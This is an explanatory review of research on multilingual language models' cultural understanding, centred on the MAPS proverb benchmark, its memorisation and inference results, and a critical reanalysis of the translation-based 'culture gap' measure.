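# How the language of a prompt affects a language model's grasp of other cultures: proverbs, translation and values

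## What it means for a language model to represent a culture

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train a multilingual model on text in many languages, usually with far more English than any other, and the model can then write fluently in dozens of them. It can write a language fluently without understanding much about its speakers' sayings, manners, or views of right and wrong. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, therefore measure that understanding separately.

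*Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (Liu, Koto and colleagues, 2023) compares three sayings about children and parents: the English "the apple doesn't fall far from the tree", the Indonesian "bamboo shoots are not far from the clump", and the Chinese "dragons beget dragons, phoenixes beget phoenixes, and a rat's son can dig holes". A reader could look up every word in a dictionary and still not fully understand them. The English saying uses fruit to describe family resemblance. In the Chinese one, dragons and phoenixes have a higher standing than rats, so the saying can flatter a family or put it down. A reader who knows dragons only as the monsters of European stories may take it for a threat. Speakers don't explain any of this because they expect listeners to know it already.

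*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) uses "common ground" to mean the knowledge that people in a culture can talk about and assume others share. Part of it is concepts, the categories into which people sort the world. These categories differ between languages. For example, a translator of the Danish word *kop* has to find out whether an English speaker would call the object a cup or a mug. The rest is common sense. Some of this holds everywhere, such as the knowledge that a dropped glass of juice makes a mess, but ideas about how and why people hold a wedding vary between cultures.

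### Facts, common ground and values

Culture is hard to define. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) defines it as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that emerge from people's interactions in a society. This definition is so broad that two studies can both report on a model's "cultural" ability while measuring unrelated things. At least three abilities need to be distinguished, and examples from one country can illustrate them all.

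A model can contain facts about Indonesia, such as that 98% of people there said religion was very important in their life in survey data from 2000, against 3% in China. It can also reason with Indonesian common ground. If a user in Jakarta asks for help scheduling a team lunch during Ramadan, a good answer allows for the fast even if the user doesn't mention it. Finally, a model can express values. If a researcher asks it the survey question about religion, its answer will be closer to those of some populations than others. A model could do well at any one of these and badly at the other two.

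Researchers test a model's knowledge of cultural facts by writing questions with an answer key and counting the correct answers. The questions are usually multiple choice or ask for a short written reply, though some tests hide a name in a sentence and have the model fill it in. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen give the example of a rapidly rotating tropical storm, which people in the US call a hurricane and people in Korea call a typhoon. A fixed set of such questions is called a benchmark, and researchers can use it to compare models.

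Tests of common ground describe a situation, and the model has to work out what someone in it means or ought to do. Separating this from plain recall takes a surprising amount of work, as the design of *CultureForest* (2026) illustrates. Its developers took norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on customs by country. One such norm is that bargaining is an acceptable and common way to negotiate in Afghan business meetings. A language model drafted questions, each based on three norms from the same country and topic, and people checked them. Each answer option satisfies a different combination of the three norms, and only one satisfies them all, so knowing a single norm isn't enough. In the hardest version, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing an option, and a small second model judges, for each norm, whether the answer satisfies it, violates it or does neither. Because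 every question is based on particular norms, the developers can investigate whether a model that answered wrongly lacked a norm or knew it and failed to use it. The MAPS dataset, which Liu, Koto and colleagues built from proverbs in conversation, is another test of this kind.

Questions about values have no set of correct answers to grade a model against, so researchers give the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of a real population. The closeness of the match is the model's cultural alignment with that population. A close match doesn't make the model's answers correct, and it may not be what users want. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, mention that some people want software to understand their regional dialect without replying in it. The same could easily be true of values. An Indonesian user might want a model to understand how much religion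 matters to her neighbors without wanting it to profess a faith.

Other researchers divide the field differently. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 benchmarks by whether their designers treat culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics (the meaning people make in a particular situation) or bias. Knowledge and preference correspond roughly to facts and values, and dynamics is close to common ground. Bias covers stereotypes, a separate concern. These categories overlap. The everyday-life benchmark BLEnD counts as both knowledge and dynamics. NormAd, which tests whether models can judge etiquette in 75 countries, counts as preference, although judging a described situation also takes some reasoning. *CURE* (2025) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" evaluation, following the anthropologist Clifford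 Geertz, who contrasted recording what people do with interpreting what it means to them. A test that checks only facts is thin, while a thick test requires a free answer that fits the context.

Cultures also differ in what people choose to talk about, which Hershcovich and colleagues call aboutness. Beer reviews, for example, are standard material for NLP experiments, but they mean little where nobody drinks beer.

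### The World Values Survey and its map

Studies that compare a model's values with people's often take their human data from the World Values Survey. Since 1981 a network of social scientists has run representative national surveys in almost 100 countries, in waves five to ten years apart. The questions cover topics such as religion, family, work, politics, gender equality, well-being and attitudes to foreigners.

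The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey answers to map the world's societies. They took ten indicators from the survey and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. Two dimensions accounted for more than 70% of the variation between countries, and they used these as the map's axes.

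The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Societies near the bottom put more weight on religion, deference to authority and national pride than those near the top, and are more likely to reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Survival values emphasize economic and physical security and are associated with low trust and low tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values emphasize tolerance, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions. Morocco and Bangladesh are at the lower left, and the Nordic countries are at the upper right. Russia combines secular-rational with survival values, while most of Latin America combines traditional with self-expression values. The United States is more traditional than most rich countries,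 so "Western" is an imprecise description of a model's values.

The map is convenient because a researcher can have a model answer the same survey questions, place it as a point, and measure its distance from any country. But each country's point is an average over people who disagree. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that surveys of this kind use nationality as a proxy for culture. Critics also argue that the map represents East Asian attitudes poorly, and that the data may justify one dimension, something like modernization, just as well as two.

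### Language as a stand-in for culture

Many experiments change the language of a question without naming a country and treat that as a change of culture, which is a less reliable assumption. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a health question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people share most of a language but differ in their health beliefs, clinical norms and available resources. Arabic is spoken from Morocco to Iraq, in dialects that differ a great deal. English is an official language in Nigeria, Singapore and Ireland, and Hershcovich and colleagues reject the idea that it carries one set of worldviews.

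Language boundaries often do not match those of cultures or states. The Nordic countries have several languages but a relatively homogeneous culture. India and Switzerland each have several languages within one state. Even people who share a language and a state can have different customs. Tofu pudding, for example, is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. People can also keep a language but lose the cultural knowledge they shared. One researcher found that speakers of Vute, a language of Cameroon, who had moved away from the traditional area could no longer interpret Vute proverbs correctly and tended to take them literally.

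Researchers still use language as a proxy for culture partly because it is always available. Every question arrives in some language, whereas the user's country, beliefs and circumstances are known only if somebody states them. Habit plays a part too. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. Region was the proxy in 37 of them and language in 35, with 17 using both.

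Country is a crude proxy for culture because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, borders are political and enclose plenty of variety. But analysts of the World Values Survey report that the gaps in values between groups inside a society, such as generations or religious denominations, are five to ten times smaller than the gaps between societies. If that's right, it supports using country as a proxy and weakens the case for using a language that many countries share. How well a prompt's language indicates a culture must then depend on the language. A question in Danish very probably comes from Denmark, so an experimenter who prompts in Danish has an obvious population to compare with, while one who prompts in Arabic has to pick a population, and the choice may change the result.

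One way around the problem is to vary the language of a question independently of the culture it is about, as *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes. For example, a researcher might ask about Chinese New Year and Thanksgiving, each in both Chinese and English. If a model answers correctly about Chinese New Year only in Chinese, it has failed to carry that knowledge across languages. If it does badly in both languages, it probably lacks the knowledge.

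### Where a model's languages come from

Training begins with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, which software splits into short pieces. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece (or, in some older designs, a hidden one). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. The model uses the same numbers for every language, so a pattern it learns from English can help it in Bengali. To make the model follow instructions, developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Nobody has to label this text by culture. What a model learns about Indonesians comes from what Indonesians, and other people writing about them, happened to publish.

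English dominates because so much of the available text is in English, including a large share of the web pages, scientific papers and example conversations that developers rely on. That English text also has a slant. Hershcovich and colleagues cite an analysis of C4, a large collection of English web text, which found it skewed toward US government institutions and mainstream US media. A filter meant to remove slurs and obscenities had also removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

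A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, and the number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Liu and colleagues report a standard classification in which class 5 has the most resources. English, Chinese and German are in class 5, Russian is in class 4, and Indonesian and Bengali are in class 3, although Bengali has more than twice as many native speakers as German. Many smaller languages have far less text than Bengali or Indonesian.

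### Why researchers test with proverbs

Proverbs have an unusual combination of properties that helps separate what a model has memorized from what it understands. The historian of science Steven Shapin (2001) describes them as "mnemonically robust" and "referentially flexible", meaning that people remember the exact words and apply them to all sorts of situations. Since the wording is fixed, a researcher can test memorization by deleting the last word and checking whether the model restores it. To test understanding, the researcher can put the proverb into a conversation and ask what the speaker means by it. The answer depends on the situation, so the model can't get it from memory of the wording alone.

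Many proverbs are also figurative, so the speaker means something other than what the words literally say. Others are literal, such as "An apple a day keeps the doctor away," which recommends eating apples. A model that interprets words only literally can understand that proverb, but it will miss that "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" means children resemble their parents.

Proverbs are also tied to places, though only loosely. The Chinese proverbs that Liu and colleagues collected mention dragons and phoenixes but not milk or cheese, whereas dairy products do appear in the proverbs of other languages. But the underlying lesson is often one that people everywhere would recognize, and proverbs spread from one culture to another. Versions of the warning that no flies enter a shut mouth are current in Spain, France and Ethiopia, and the saying goes back to ancient Babylon. A model that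 interprets a Chinese proverb correctly may have learned something about China, or it may have matched the saying to a similar English one.

Native speakers don't always agree on what a proverb means either. *Myth and Language* repeats a report that half the new students at an American university took "a rolling stone gathers no moss" as a warning against staying put. The older reading warns against moving around. A researcher in Ghana collected twelve interpretations of one Akan proverb. An answer key for a proverb without context would have to pick one reading and mark the others wrong. Seeing the proverb used in a conversation narrows the choice, because what the speakers have just said usually shows which reading they mean.

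## The MAPS test: knowing a proverb and understanding it in conversation

Liu and colleagues built MAPS (MulticulturAl Proverbs and Sayings) to test whether a model that remembers a proverb also understands a person who uses it. They released the test in 2023 and published the study at NAACL, a major NLP conference, in June 2024. Several later studies reuse its items or copy its design.

### Building the dataset

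MAPS contains 2,313 proverbs: 424 in English, 420 in Russian, 371 in Indonesian, 370 in Bengali, and 364 each in Chinese and German. The researchers collected them, along with explanations, from the volunteer-written sites Wikiquote and Wiktionary. They set aside 30 proverbs per language as worked examples for prompts, which left between 334 and 394 per language for testing. Language models train on pages like these, which often explain what a proverb means, so sayings that people use only in speech would probably make a harder test.

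For each proverb, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, draft a very short conversation ending in the proverb. Native speakers accepted the draft or wrote a new one. They kept about a fifth of the Indonesian and German drafts and none in the other four languages. GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with figurative proverbs. The instructions for the native speakers give an example of a conversation to reject, in which one person says "My dog is barking" and the other replies that barking dogs seldom bite. The proverb is about people who make threats, so a conversation about an actual dog misuses it.

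The team used a different process for the Russian and Bengali dialogues because of quality problems. It wrote them in English, machine-translated them, and had native speakers correct the translations in two rounds. The proverbs are still Russian and Bengali, but the situations around them may be less typical of life in Russia or Bengal than if someone had written them in Russian or Bengali.

The native speakers then wrote two answers to the question of what the speaker means, one correct and one that negates it. They also labeled each proverb as figurative or literal. A separate group of native speakers checked a sample of 100 items in each language. They accepted an answer if it fitted one possible interpretation of the proverb, and revised the options where necessary.

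In one Indonesian item, the first person asks how the second person's boss reacted to hearing about a mistake. The second person replies that the boss reacted badly, explaining didn't help, and the penalty stands, then adds *Nasi sudah menjadi bubur*, "the rice has become porridge." Nobody can turn porridge back into rice, so the proverb means that it's too late to undo something. Option A, the correct answer, is that the second person can do nothing to change the boss's reaction. Option B is that they still can.

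A reader who had never heard the proverb might still choose A, because the speaker has already tried to explain and failed. Some other items are easier still. In an English one, a person who missed a promotion but got a raise hears that "half a loaf is better than none." The options are that a raise is better than nothing and that a raise is worth nothing, and the correct one repeats much of the proverb's wording. Neither item offers a literal reading of its proverb as the wrong answer, so a model that took the proverbs literally could still get both right.

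### Completing a proverb from memory

Liu and colleagues tested open models, which anyone can download and run, available by 2023. These ranged from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The most important here are mT0-XXL (13 billion parameters), BLOOMZ (7.1 billion) and LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion). Their developers trained the first two to follow instructions in many languages, though BLOOMZ doesn't officially support German or Russian. LLaMA-2 is primarily an English model.

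To test memory, the researchers removed the last word of each proverb and had the model generate the most likely continuation. They tried five prompts, including the incomplete proverb alone and versions that added a request such as "Complete this proverb." They counted a proverb as memorized if the model produced the missing word for any of the five prompts. They reasoned that "no pain, no" could have many endings in ordinary English, including "medication", so a model that produces "gain" has most likely seen the saying before.

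This count is generous, since one success in five tries is enough and a model can sometimes guess the ending from rhyme or grammar. It also measures only knowledge of the wording. Liu and colleagues assume that a model that has seen a proverb often enough to complete it has usually also seen it explained or used. This is plausible, but they didn't check it.

Larger models completed more proverbs. The models did best in English and Chinese, and much worse in Indonesian, Bengali and Russian. Liu and colleagues present these results as charts, so the approximate counts here are calculated from percentages elsewhere in the study. LLaMA-2 13B completed about 264 of the 394 English proverbs and 86 of the 334 Chinese ones, while mT0-XXL completed about 94 and 54. BLOOMZ completed about 268 of the English proverbs, and the researchers note that fewer than 50 of the Chinese ones were in its "not memorized"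 group. They looked for a trait the memorized proverbs shared, such as being short, famous or literal, but found none. They suspect that results differed between languages because the models had seen more text in some than in others.

### Choosing what the speaker means

In the main test, which Liu and colleagues call the inference task, the prompt asks "What does the person mean by the proverb?" and then gives the proverb, the dialogue and the two options. Instead of having the model write out an answer, the researchers count whichever letter, "A" or "B", it scores higher as the next piece of text as its choice. Guessing would get half of the items right.

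The correct answer is A about as often as B, which matters because some models favor one letter. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Arabic proverbs and two answer options. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 93% when the correct explanation always came first and 25% when it always came second. Balancing the letters brings such a model's overall score down to near chance.

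The question and labels are in English for every item, because earlier studies had found that multilingual models do better with English prompts. In a Bengali item, only the proverb, dialogue and answers are in Bengali. MAPS therefore compares how models handle content in different languages, but it can't show whether a model would understand a Bengali proverb better if the question were in Bengali too.

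The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, with literal and figurative proverbs separated.

| Language | mT0-XXL, literal | mT0-XXL, figurative | LLaMA-2 13B, literal | LLaMA-2 13B, figurative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.01 | 82.95 | 81.36 | 76.50 |
| German | 88.74 | 83.61 | 72.19 | 65.03 |
| Russian | 87.80 | 76.99 | 67.07 | 59.73 |
| Chinese | 81.77 | 83.09 | 53.12 | 54.23 |
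| Indonesian | 84.00 | 84.96 | 54.66 | 58.27 |
| Bengali | 63.23 | 69.85 | 47.05 | 49.63 |

On both kinds of proverb combined, mT0-XXL got about 85% right in English and 69% in Bengali. Guessing would get 50% right, so these figures understate the gap between the two languages. Chance-corrected accuracy, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. On that scale, mT0-XXL scored 0.70 in English and 0.37 in Bengali. LLaMA-2 13B was barely above guessing in Chinese and slightly below it in Bengali.

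At least part of mT0-XXL's low Bengali score comes from the model and not from badly translated dialogues. The Russian dialogues went through the same translation process, and mT0-XXL got about 82% of the Russian items right. Aya-101, another multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, roughly matched mT0-XXL in most languages but did noticeably better in Bengali.

To see whether memorizing a proverb helped a model understand it, Liu and colleagues compared three models' accuracy on the proverbs each had memorized and on the rest. In English, mT0-XXL got 86.17% of its memorized proverbs right and 84.33% of the others. In Chinese, it got 81.48% and 82.50%. These differences are too small to mean anything. The model had memorized only 54 Chinese proverbs, so one more correct answer among them would have reversed the Chinese result. BLOOMZ, however, got 77.23% of its memorized English proverbs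 right and 65.07% of the others, and a 12-point gap on samples of this size is unlikely to be luck. Memorization may have helped, or the memorized proverbs may have been easier for some other reason.

The study's summary that memorization "does not indicate" understanding is therefore a little too strong for BLOOMZ, but the rest of the data supports two narrower claims. A model doesn't need to have memorized a proverb to interpret it, since mT0-XXL correctly interpreted 84% of the English proverbs it couldn't complete. Memorizing a proverb also isn't enough to interpret it, since LLaMA-2 13B completed 86 Chinese proverbs but chose the right meaning for only 47 of them, barely better than chance. LLaMA-2 may have misunderstood the Chinese dialogues rather than the proverbs, but a completion test alone wouldn't have revealed either problem.

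### Figurative proverbs

All five models that Liu and colleagues compared did worse on figurative proverbs than on literal ones in English, German and Russian. The difference varied a lot. For mT0-XXL, it was 4 points in English and almost 11 in Russian.

In Chinese, all five models scored higher on the figurative proverbs than on the literal ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that memorizing less may leave a model better at abstract reasoning, but it's hard to put much weight on this. The difference for mT0-XXL is 1.3 points, or about two answers, and LLaMA-2 13B was close to guessing on both kinds. The largest difference, from 53% to 62% for a smaller version of BLOOMZ, could still be chance with so few items. BLOOMZ at 7.1 billion parameters also did better on figurative proverbs, even though it had memorized most of the Chinese proverbs, which is the opposite of what we would expect if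 memorizing less helped. It is safer to conclude only that figurative proverbs were no harder than literal ones in Chinese. One possible reason is that different people labeled each language, and the Chinese annotators may have drawn the line between figurative and literal differently.

The mix of proverbs also differs between languages. About four in five Bengali and Indonesian test items are figurative, compared with just over two in five Chinese ones, so comparing overall scores partly means comparing different kinds of proverb. But even on figurative items alone, mT0-XXL scored 13 points lower in Bengali than in English.

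### Asking for the wrong answer, and asking nothing

Liu and colleagues changed the question to "What does the person not mean by the proverb?" and left everything else the same. Every model that had done well on the original question did badly on this one, except mT0, even though there were only two options and a model that can identify what the speaker means should be able to pick the other. The gaps between languages also widened as the models got larger.

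A model that had scored 85% on the original test would score 15% on this one if it ignored "not" and chose the same options. The better such a model had done originally, the worse it would do now, and in many cases the larger models did do worse. The researchers saw the same pattern with four other wordings that didn't use "not", such as an instruction to pick the wrong answer. They think mT0 may have avoided this because it was trained to follow instructions, but BLOOMZ was trained in the same way and failed.

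Liu and colleagues suspected that models have a bias towards correct answers, because people who write on the web are mostly looking for solutions rather than mistakes. To check, they deleted the question and left only the proverb, the dialogue and the two options. BLOOMZ, mT0 and LLaMA-2 still scored above chance in several languages. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because, in their view, a person who saw no question would be confused and an ideal model would choose at random.

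That seems too harsh, because most people who saw a conversation followed by one true and one false statement about it would guess that they should pick the true one. To do so, they would have to understand the conversation. The experiment does show that a model can score well on MAPS without using the question, by choosing whichever option fits best with the text above it. Together with the wrong-answer results, this suggests that many of these models did so. An experimenter could test whether they relied on the proverb or just on the rest of the dialogue by deleting only the proverb.

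Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered mT0-XXL's English score, from about 85% to 78% with two examples and 68% with five, although people usually do better after seeing a few solved items. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the prompt. Whatever the cause, the test items did not change, so some of the errors had little to do with proverbs.

Newer models do much better when asked for the wrong answer. Attia and colleagues asked 22 models, released up to mid-2025, to pick the incorrect explanation of Arabic proverbs. The models' average accuracy was 82.71%, compared with 86.57% when they were asked for the correct one. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 97.98% on both tasks. But Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from 2024, fell from 89.90% on the correct explanations to 69.19% on the incorrect ones.

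### Later runs of MAPS

Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues (2024) later ran MAPS on stronger models in *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models*. They used the figurative items in all six languages, again with English instructions. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Qwen2-72B |
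|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| German | 87.7 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Russian | 83.8 | 87.7 | 91.4 | 93.3 |
| Chinese | 87.4 | 92.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Indonesian | 85.2 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Bengali | 51.0 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 89.6 |

Qwen2-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best overall. It scored 20 points higher than mT0-XXL had on the Bengali figurative items, and 15 points higher on the English ones. All four models still scored lowest in Bengali, where GPT-3.5 was around chance despite getting 97% in English. When the prompt included a worked example and asked for an explanation of the proverb before the answer, Qwen2-72B reached 99% in English and 91% in Bengali.

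Khoshtab and colleagues conclude that the test is close to saturation in many languages, meaning that scores are now too high to distinguish among good models. They attribute this to training data that contains the proverbs and their meanings. That explanation is likely, given where MAPS came from, but they didn't test it. The dataset has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on its items and answers.

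In 2025, Attia and colleagues tested their 22 models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on the English items. The models averaged 95.66% when given the dialogue, and the best, Qwen2.5-32B, got only 3 of the 394 items wrong. At that level, a wrong answer may be due as much to the item as to the model, and models released in 2026 have almost no room to improve.

They also gave the models each proverb and its two answers without the dialogue, and the average fell only to 90.86%. On the English items, most of these models could choose the right answer just by matching it to the proverb, which casts some doubt on the idea that the conversation is what makes MAPS a test of understanding. The dialogue helped some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, scored 88% without it and 97% with it.

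The same run offers better evidence than the original that how well a model remembers the wording of proverbs can differ from how well it understands them. Attia and colleagues had the models supply the last word of each English proverb, this time with a single prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 93.91%. Jais-13B, whose developers concentrated on Arabic and English, scored only 36%, yet it chose the right meaning 92% of the time when given the dialogue.

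More tempting wrong answers would make the test harder. Khoshtab and colleagues tried this on a set of Persian idioms they had built in the style of MAPS. In 60 items, they replaced the wrong answer with the idiom's literal meaning, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy dropped by about 8 points. That is only about five questions, but a model has little chance to make the mistake of taking the idiom literally on the original MAPS items, where the wrong answer is usually just the right one negated.

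## How the culture gap in translation is calculated, and what it captures

A model may fail on a Chinese proverb because it is weak in Chinese, or because it handles Chinese well enough but hasn't learned what people mean by the saying. Translating the proverb into a language the model handles better should help only with the first problem. Other researchers had got good results by translating foreign text into English before giving it to a model. Liu and colleagues wanted to show that this approach has a limit when the text depends on culture, so they translated the Chinese items of MAPS into English and tested mT0-XXL and LLaMA-2 13B on them.

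### Machine translation, then correction by hand

The researchers first ran every Chinese proverb, dialogue and answer through Google Translate. They then made a second version by hand, correcting the proverb translations and fixing the grammar of the dialogues and answers. They also replaced Chinese names and places, changing XiaoMing to Michael, for example, in case a model couldn't tell whether a name belonged to a person or a place.

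Some of the machine translations were badly wrong. Google Translate rendered 大三 as "junior", and the phrase can refer to a third-year university student, but in the proverb it means that someone is three years older. Cultural knowledge would not help a model much in interpreting a proverb mistranslated in this way.

Both models did better on the corrected version, and Liu and colleagues treat the improvement as the language gap:

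language gap = Acc(HT) − Acc(MT)

Acc is accuracy, HT is the hand-corrected translation and MT is the machine translation. LLaMA-2 scored 54.19% on the machine-translated items and 59.28% on the corrected ones, the second figure being calculated from others in the study. Its language gap was about 5.1 points, or 17 of the 334 items. Some of that gap may come from changing names, such as XiaoMing to Michael, because the researchers did this at the same time as they corrected the translations.

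The culture gap is the accuracy still missing after the correction:

culture gap = |Acc(HT) − max(Acc(source), Acc(target))|

Here the source score is the model's accuracy on the Chinese items in Chinese, and the target score is its accuracy on the original English items. The formula uses whichever is higher. Liu and colleagues write that the gap would ideally be 0, but they report 5.73 points for mT0-XXL and 19.40 for LLaMA-2 13B. When they translated the English items into Chinese for mT0, the gap was 5.33.

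### Working the numbers again

The study reports most of the underlying scores only as partial figures or in charts, so the totals in this table were calculated from its separate figures for literal and figurative proverbs and from the published gaps.

| Items | mT0-XXL | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| English proverbs in English | 84.77% (334 of 394) | 78.68% (310 of 394) |
| Chinese proverbs in Chinese | 82.34% (275 of 334) | 53.59% (179 of 334) |
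| Chinese proverbs in corrected English | 79.04% (264 of 334) | 59.28% (198 of 334) |
| English proverbs in corrected Chinese | 79.44% (313 of 394) | not tested |

For both models, the higher of the two original scores is the one for English proverbs. The published gaps of 5.73 and 19.40 therefore compare Chinese proverbs with English ones, and if the English proverbs happen to be easier, the culture gap includes that difference in difficulty.

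On the same items, mT0 got 11 fewer right in English than in Chinese, a loss of 3.3 points. LLaMA-2 got 19 more right in English, a gain of 5.7 points, as might be expected of a model with very little ability in Chinese. Translation therefore helped LLaMA-2, even though its culture gap is by far the larger of the two. The absolute value in the formula can also hide the direction of a change. A model that scored 5 points higher on the translations than on either original would have the same culture gap as one that scored 5 points lower.

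The samples are also small. The standard error of mT0's gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 2.9 points, which puts the gap about two standard errors from zero. The calculation also inflates the gap, because it takes the higher of two noisy scores and then an absolute value. By a rough calculation, a model equally good at all three sets of items would still show an average gap of about two points. LLaMA-2's gap is nearly six standard errors from zero, too large to be due to chance, though it could still come from the choice of items.

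The experiment in the other direction completes a two-by-two design for mT0, with each set of proverbs tested in each language. mT0 averaged 83.6% on proverbs in their own language and 79.2% on translated ones. This difference of 4.3 points can't be explained by English proverbs being easier or by mT0 being better at English, since each average includes the English proverbs and one set of items in English. Translation therefore probably lowers mT0's accuracy, though by slightly less than the published figures. Whether that loss is cultural depends on how good the corrected translations were.

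For LLaMA-2, a comparison with mT0 is more informative than the formula. mT0 got 79% of the corrected translations right, so most of them must be answerable from the English text. LLaMA-2 got 59% on the same text, 20 points behind mT0, but was only 6 points behind on the English proverbs. mT0's training deliberately covered Chinese, while LLaMA-2's was mostly English, so mT0 may have learned things about Chinese sayings that help it even when answering questions about them in English. This is probably the study's best evidence for a culture gap, although mT0's training in following instructions may also have helped, and differences between models tend to be larger on harder items.

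Chinese may also be an extreme case. Liu and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 on uncorrected machine translations into English from the other four languages. Translation raised its score by 5 points for German, 8 for Russian, 12 for Indonesian and 13 for Bengali, but by only 0.6 for Chinese. They remark that the remaining shortfall from English grows with a language's geographical distance. Indonesian doesn't fit this pattern, because Indonesia is farther from England than Bengal is, but the Indonesian shortfall (9 points) is about half the Bengali one (17).

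### What a cleaner test would need

A better experiment would use the same items in both languages and report how the model's answers changed on each one. Liu and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't tell how many items mT0 lost and gained to reach its net loss of 11 Chinese items. If it lost 15 and gained 4, a sign test gives a probability of about 2% that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. If it lost 30 and gained 19, the probability is about 15%, and the net loss would be weak evidence of a real change.

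Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, do give these counts for questions from MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice benchmark on academic and professional subjects. They had a language model translate a Chinese version of MMLU back into English. Of 209 questions, GPT-4o got 10 right only in the original English and 4 only in the version translated back from Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 2.9 points, about as much as mT0's on the Chinese proverbs, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 18% of the time.

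Correcting mistakes may not be enough, because an accurate translation can still read like a translation. In the same study, Lin, Liu and Li had a language model rewrite translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese while keeping the content and answers fixed. Accuracy rose by about 10 points (excluding one model whose answers were hard to parse) on the questions they had picked beforehand as keeping the most traces of English, but it didn't rise on those with few traces. If the corrected MAPS items still sounded odd in English, some of the calculated culture gap is still due to language.

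The other thing missing is a comparison with human readers, who also find proverbs from abroad harder. Liu and colleagues relate the culture gap to pragmatic failure, in which a listener understands the words but not what the speaker means by them. They mention second-language speakers who have learned the grammar without the cultural knowledge. An English speaker reading about Michael and a translated Chinese proverb is in a similar position, and would probably do worse on these items than on English proverbs they grew up with.

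Testing English speakers who know no Chinese would show how much of the meaning comes across from the text alone. Testing people who know both languages and the Chinese proverbs would show whether the translation had preserved the meaning. If they made mistakes in English that they didn't make in Chinese, the translation would be the cause.

Zero could still be the right goal for a model. A multilingual model has read a great deal of Chinese, which most English speakers haven't, so we might expect it to do better than they would. But without a human score, we can't conclude from a gap of 5 points that a model understands foreign proverbs worse than people do, since their gap may well be larger.

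### Persian stories and other tests in two languages

Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment with *PerCul*, a set of 592 multiple-choice questions about short Persian stories. Each story implies something from Iranian culture without naming it. In one, a girl tells her mother that she came first in an exam. Her mother fetches a small container, the room fills with fragrant smoke, and she circles her daughter while silently reciting a prayer. The correct answer is that she burned *espand*, seeds that people burn to ward off the evil eye. A tempting wrong answer is that she lit an incense stick.

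Native Persian speakers chose the topics and supplied the details. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the stories, and people then revised them. Human readers got 93% of the questions right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 81.7%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the stories into English. If the models understood Persian stories mainly by way of their English, this should have helped, but the accuracy of the best models fell by between 6.6% and 14.5%. To find out why, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues went through the questions that Claude had answered correctly in Persian and wrongly in English:

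- In about 27%, the translation was wrong. Persian has separate words for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and crystal sugar, for example, and all of them came out as "sugar bowl".
- In about 19%, the translation was correct but lost a nuance, such as the significance of treating bread with respect.
- In the other 54%, the translation was accurate and Claude still got the answer wrong.

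In MAPS terms, the mistranslations belong to the language gap, the last group belongs to the culture gap, and the lost nuances fall somewhere in between. Claude also got a smaller number of questions right only in English. The translator had sometimes added an explanation that gave the answer away or nearly did, such as translating *tombak* as "Tombak (a type of Persian drum)".

Later papers have treated these findings as more settled than they are. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) cites the MAPS gap as significant and describes the PerCul drop as demonstrating that models' cultural knowledge doesn't transfer across languages. In PerCul's own breakdown, almost half of Claude's losses began with the translation. Claude had also drafted some of the Persian stories, which alone may have made the Persian versions easier for it. The human readers saw only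 the Persian, so PerCul can't show how much harder the English stories would be for a person.

Other studies have asked models the same questions in two languages, with mixed results. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, eight models scored an average of 8.8 points higher on everyday questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English. For Indonesia, the advantage of the local language was 15.7 points. For Iran, the models did about a point worse in Persian than in English, partly because some of them had little or no training in Persian.

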